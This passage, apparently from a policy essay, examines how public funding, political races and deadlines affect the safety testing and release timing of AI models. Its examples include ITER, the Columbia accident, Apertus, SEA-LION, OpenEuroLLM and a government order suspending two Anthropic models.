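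Money that a legislature approves may also go to something other than safety. According to a passage from the Columbia accident investigators' report, which committee chairman Sherwood Boehlert read at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing after the accident, NASA had cut the shuttle's budget further after Congress passed it and spent the money on other activities.

Public budgets can cause long delays as well as haste. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the EU and six countries are building in southern France. In 2006 they expected to start it up in 2016. Under the plan its managers announced in 2024, research will start in 2034 and the reactor will run on its full fusion fuel in 2039. The members supply most of the reactor as finished parts, partly so that their own industries get the work, and a late part from one member can hold up all the others. A member's legislature can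 also cut its funding. For 2008 the American government asked Congress for about $160 million for ITER and received about $11 million.

Some of ITER's delay served safety and quality. In 2022 the French nuclear regulator stopped a crucial stage of assembly over safety questions, and ITER's managers decided to repair defective parts before continuing. They had no lender who needed them to start up on time. But most of the delay was unrelated to safety, and an AI lab's chips would be outdated long before a delay like ITER's ended. In the base case, three years of delay would cost the public €6 billion, twice what the extra testing is worth.

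### The public models that already exist

Governments have already paid for several AI models. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on a public supercomputer. In July 2025 they promised to release it in late summer, and they released it on 2 September. They published the training data and methods with the model, along with results on bias, toxic language and harmful requests. Taylor and Tan describe in *Public AI is the new multilateralism* how cloud companies and public computing centres in several countries then pooled computing power so that anyone could use Apertus for free.

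AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The government announced S$70 million for this work in 2023. AI Singapore released the first models that December and had reached a fourth generation by August 2025. Later versions adapt open models from companies such as Meta and Google. The developers warned in the documentation for several releases that they had not trained the model to be safe, and told users to do that themselves.

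OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, started work in February 2025, and its leaders planned a first version for mid-2026. Its budget is €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU. The whole budget is less than a tenth of the $0.5 billion that Abecassis and colleagues give for the leading training run of 2025, although the project also receives time on public supercomputers.

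SEA-LION shows that a lab without investors may still release models often and leave safety work to others. Apertus came out on schedule, but there is no public record of whether its testers wanted more time, so it may have been on time because the work went well or because nobody was willing to miss the date.

We can learn little from labs behind the frontier about how public funding affects caution. Taylor and Tan, who support public AI, acknowledge a gap between models like Apertus and those like GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3.1. Anyone who wants to misuse a model can already download a more capable one, so holding back a weaker one prevents little harm. Suppose six more months of testing would cut the chance of a €100 billion accident by only 0.01 percentage points. The testing would be worth €10 million to the public, and even a very careful lab would release the model if delay cost more than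 that. These labs have probably never faced the choice in the base case.

### Programmes that governments call a race

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models for research. His order described a race for global technological dominance and compared the programme's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the system working on at least one of them.

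No lender or customer set those dates. They apply to a research system, so the department could meet them without releasing a dangerous model to the public, and it could choose an easy problem for its demonstration. But a demonstration is easier to check than careful testing, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem can arise even if no payment depends on meeting the dates. Officials' careers and next year's budget may depend on it instead.

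The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that talk of a race can also undermine safety internationally. If American labs warn about dangerous models while also calling for a lead over China, China may see safety standards as a way to hold it back. Both governments might then bring their labs under closer control. This is a prediction, and it would apply to labs with any kind of funding.

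A government that thinks it is in a race can still hold a model back. In June 2026, an order from the American government led Anthropic to suspend two models. The government believed that users could get around the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5, while Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify the order. The Cairo Review treats the dispute as the first real test of who decides whether a model is ready. But the order restricted a private company's product, and the government might be less willing to hold back a model that it had paid for and that a president had promised.

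### What a fair comparison would need

The swine flu campaign and the Columbia accident show that public bodies can rush without debts or sales. They don't show whether debts or sales would have made things worse, because there was no similar programme financed differently to compare with either one. The closest comparison is between two periods of the shuttle programme. NASA lost one shuttle in the 25 flights up to Challenger, when it had commercial customers, and one in the next 88. But after Challenger it also redesigned the boosters and flew less often than it had planned, and one accident in each period is far too few for a reliable comparison.

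The flu campaigns of 1976 and 2009 have a similar problem. Congress paid for the first, and several European governments used their sleeping contracts for the second. But there really was a pandemic in 2009, so governments had a much better reason to hurry.

A fair comparison would need several labs that have similar models and face the same government and elections, but are funded differently. Each would have to record how much time its testers asked for, how much they got and what they found. Finished models and launch dates alone would not show whether managers had turned down a request for more testing time.

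A government could set up such a comparison itself in a future competition like Germany's. The organisers could randomly assign half the teams to receive fixed grants and the other half to receive milestone payments with the same expected total. The rules for eliminating teams would have to be the same for both groups. With only ten teams, the results would reveal a large effect but probably miss a small one.

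Researchers could also follow one lab as its funding changed. Under the *CERN for AI* plan, income from licence fees and rent might have to grow after the third year. If testing times fell as this income grew, researchers could rule out some other explanations, because the lab would still have many of the same managers and political sponsors. But its models would also have become more capable and its rivals might have changed, so researchers would need to compare it with a second lab whose funding had stayed the same. Both labs would have to start keeping records before their first release.
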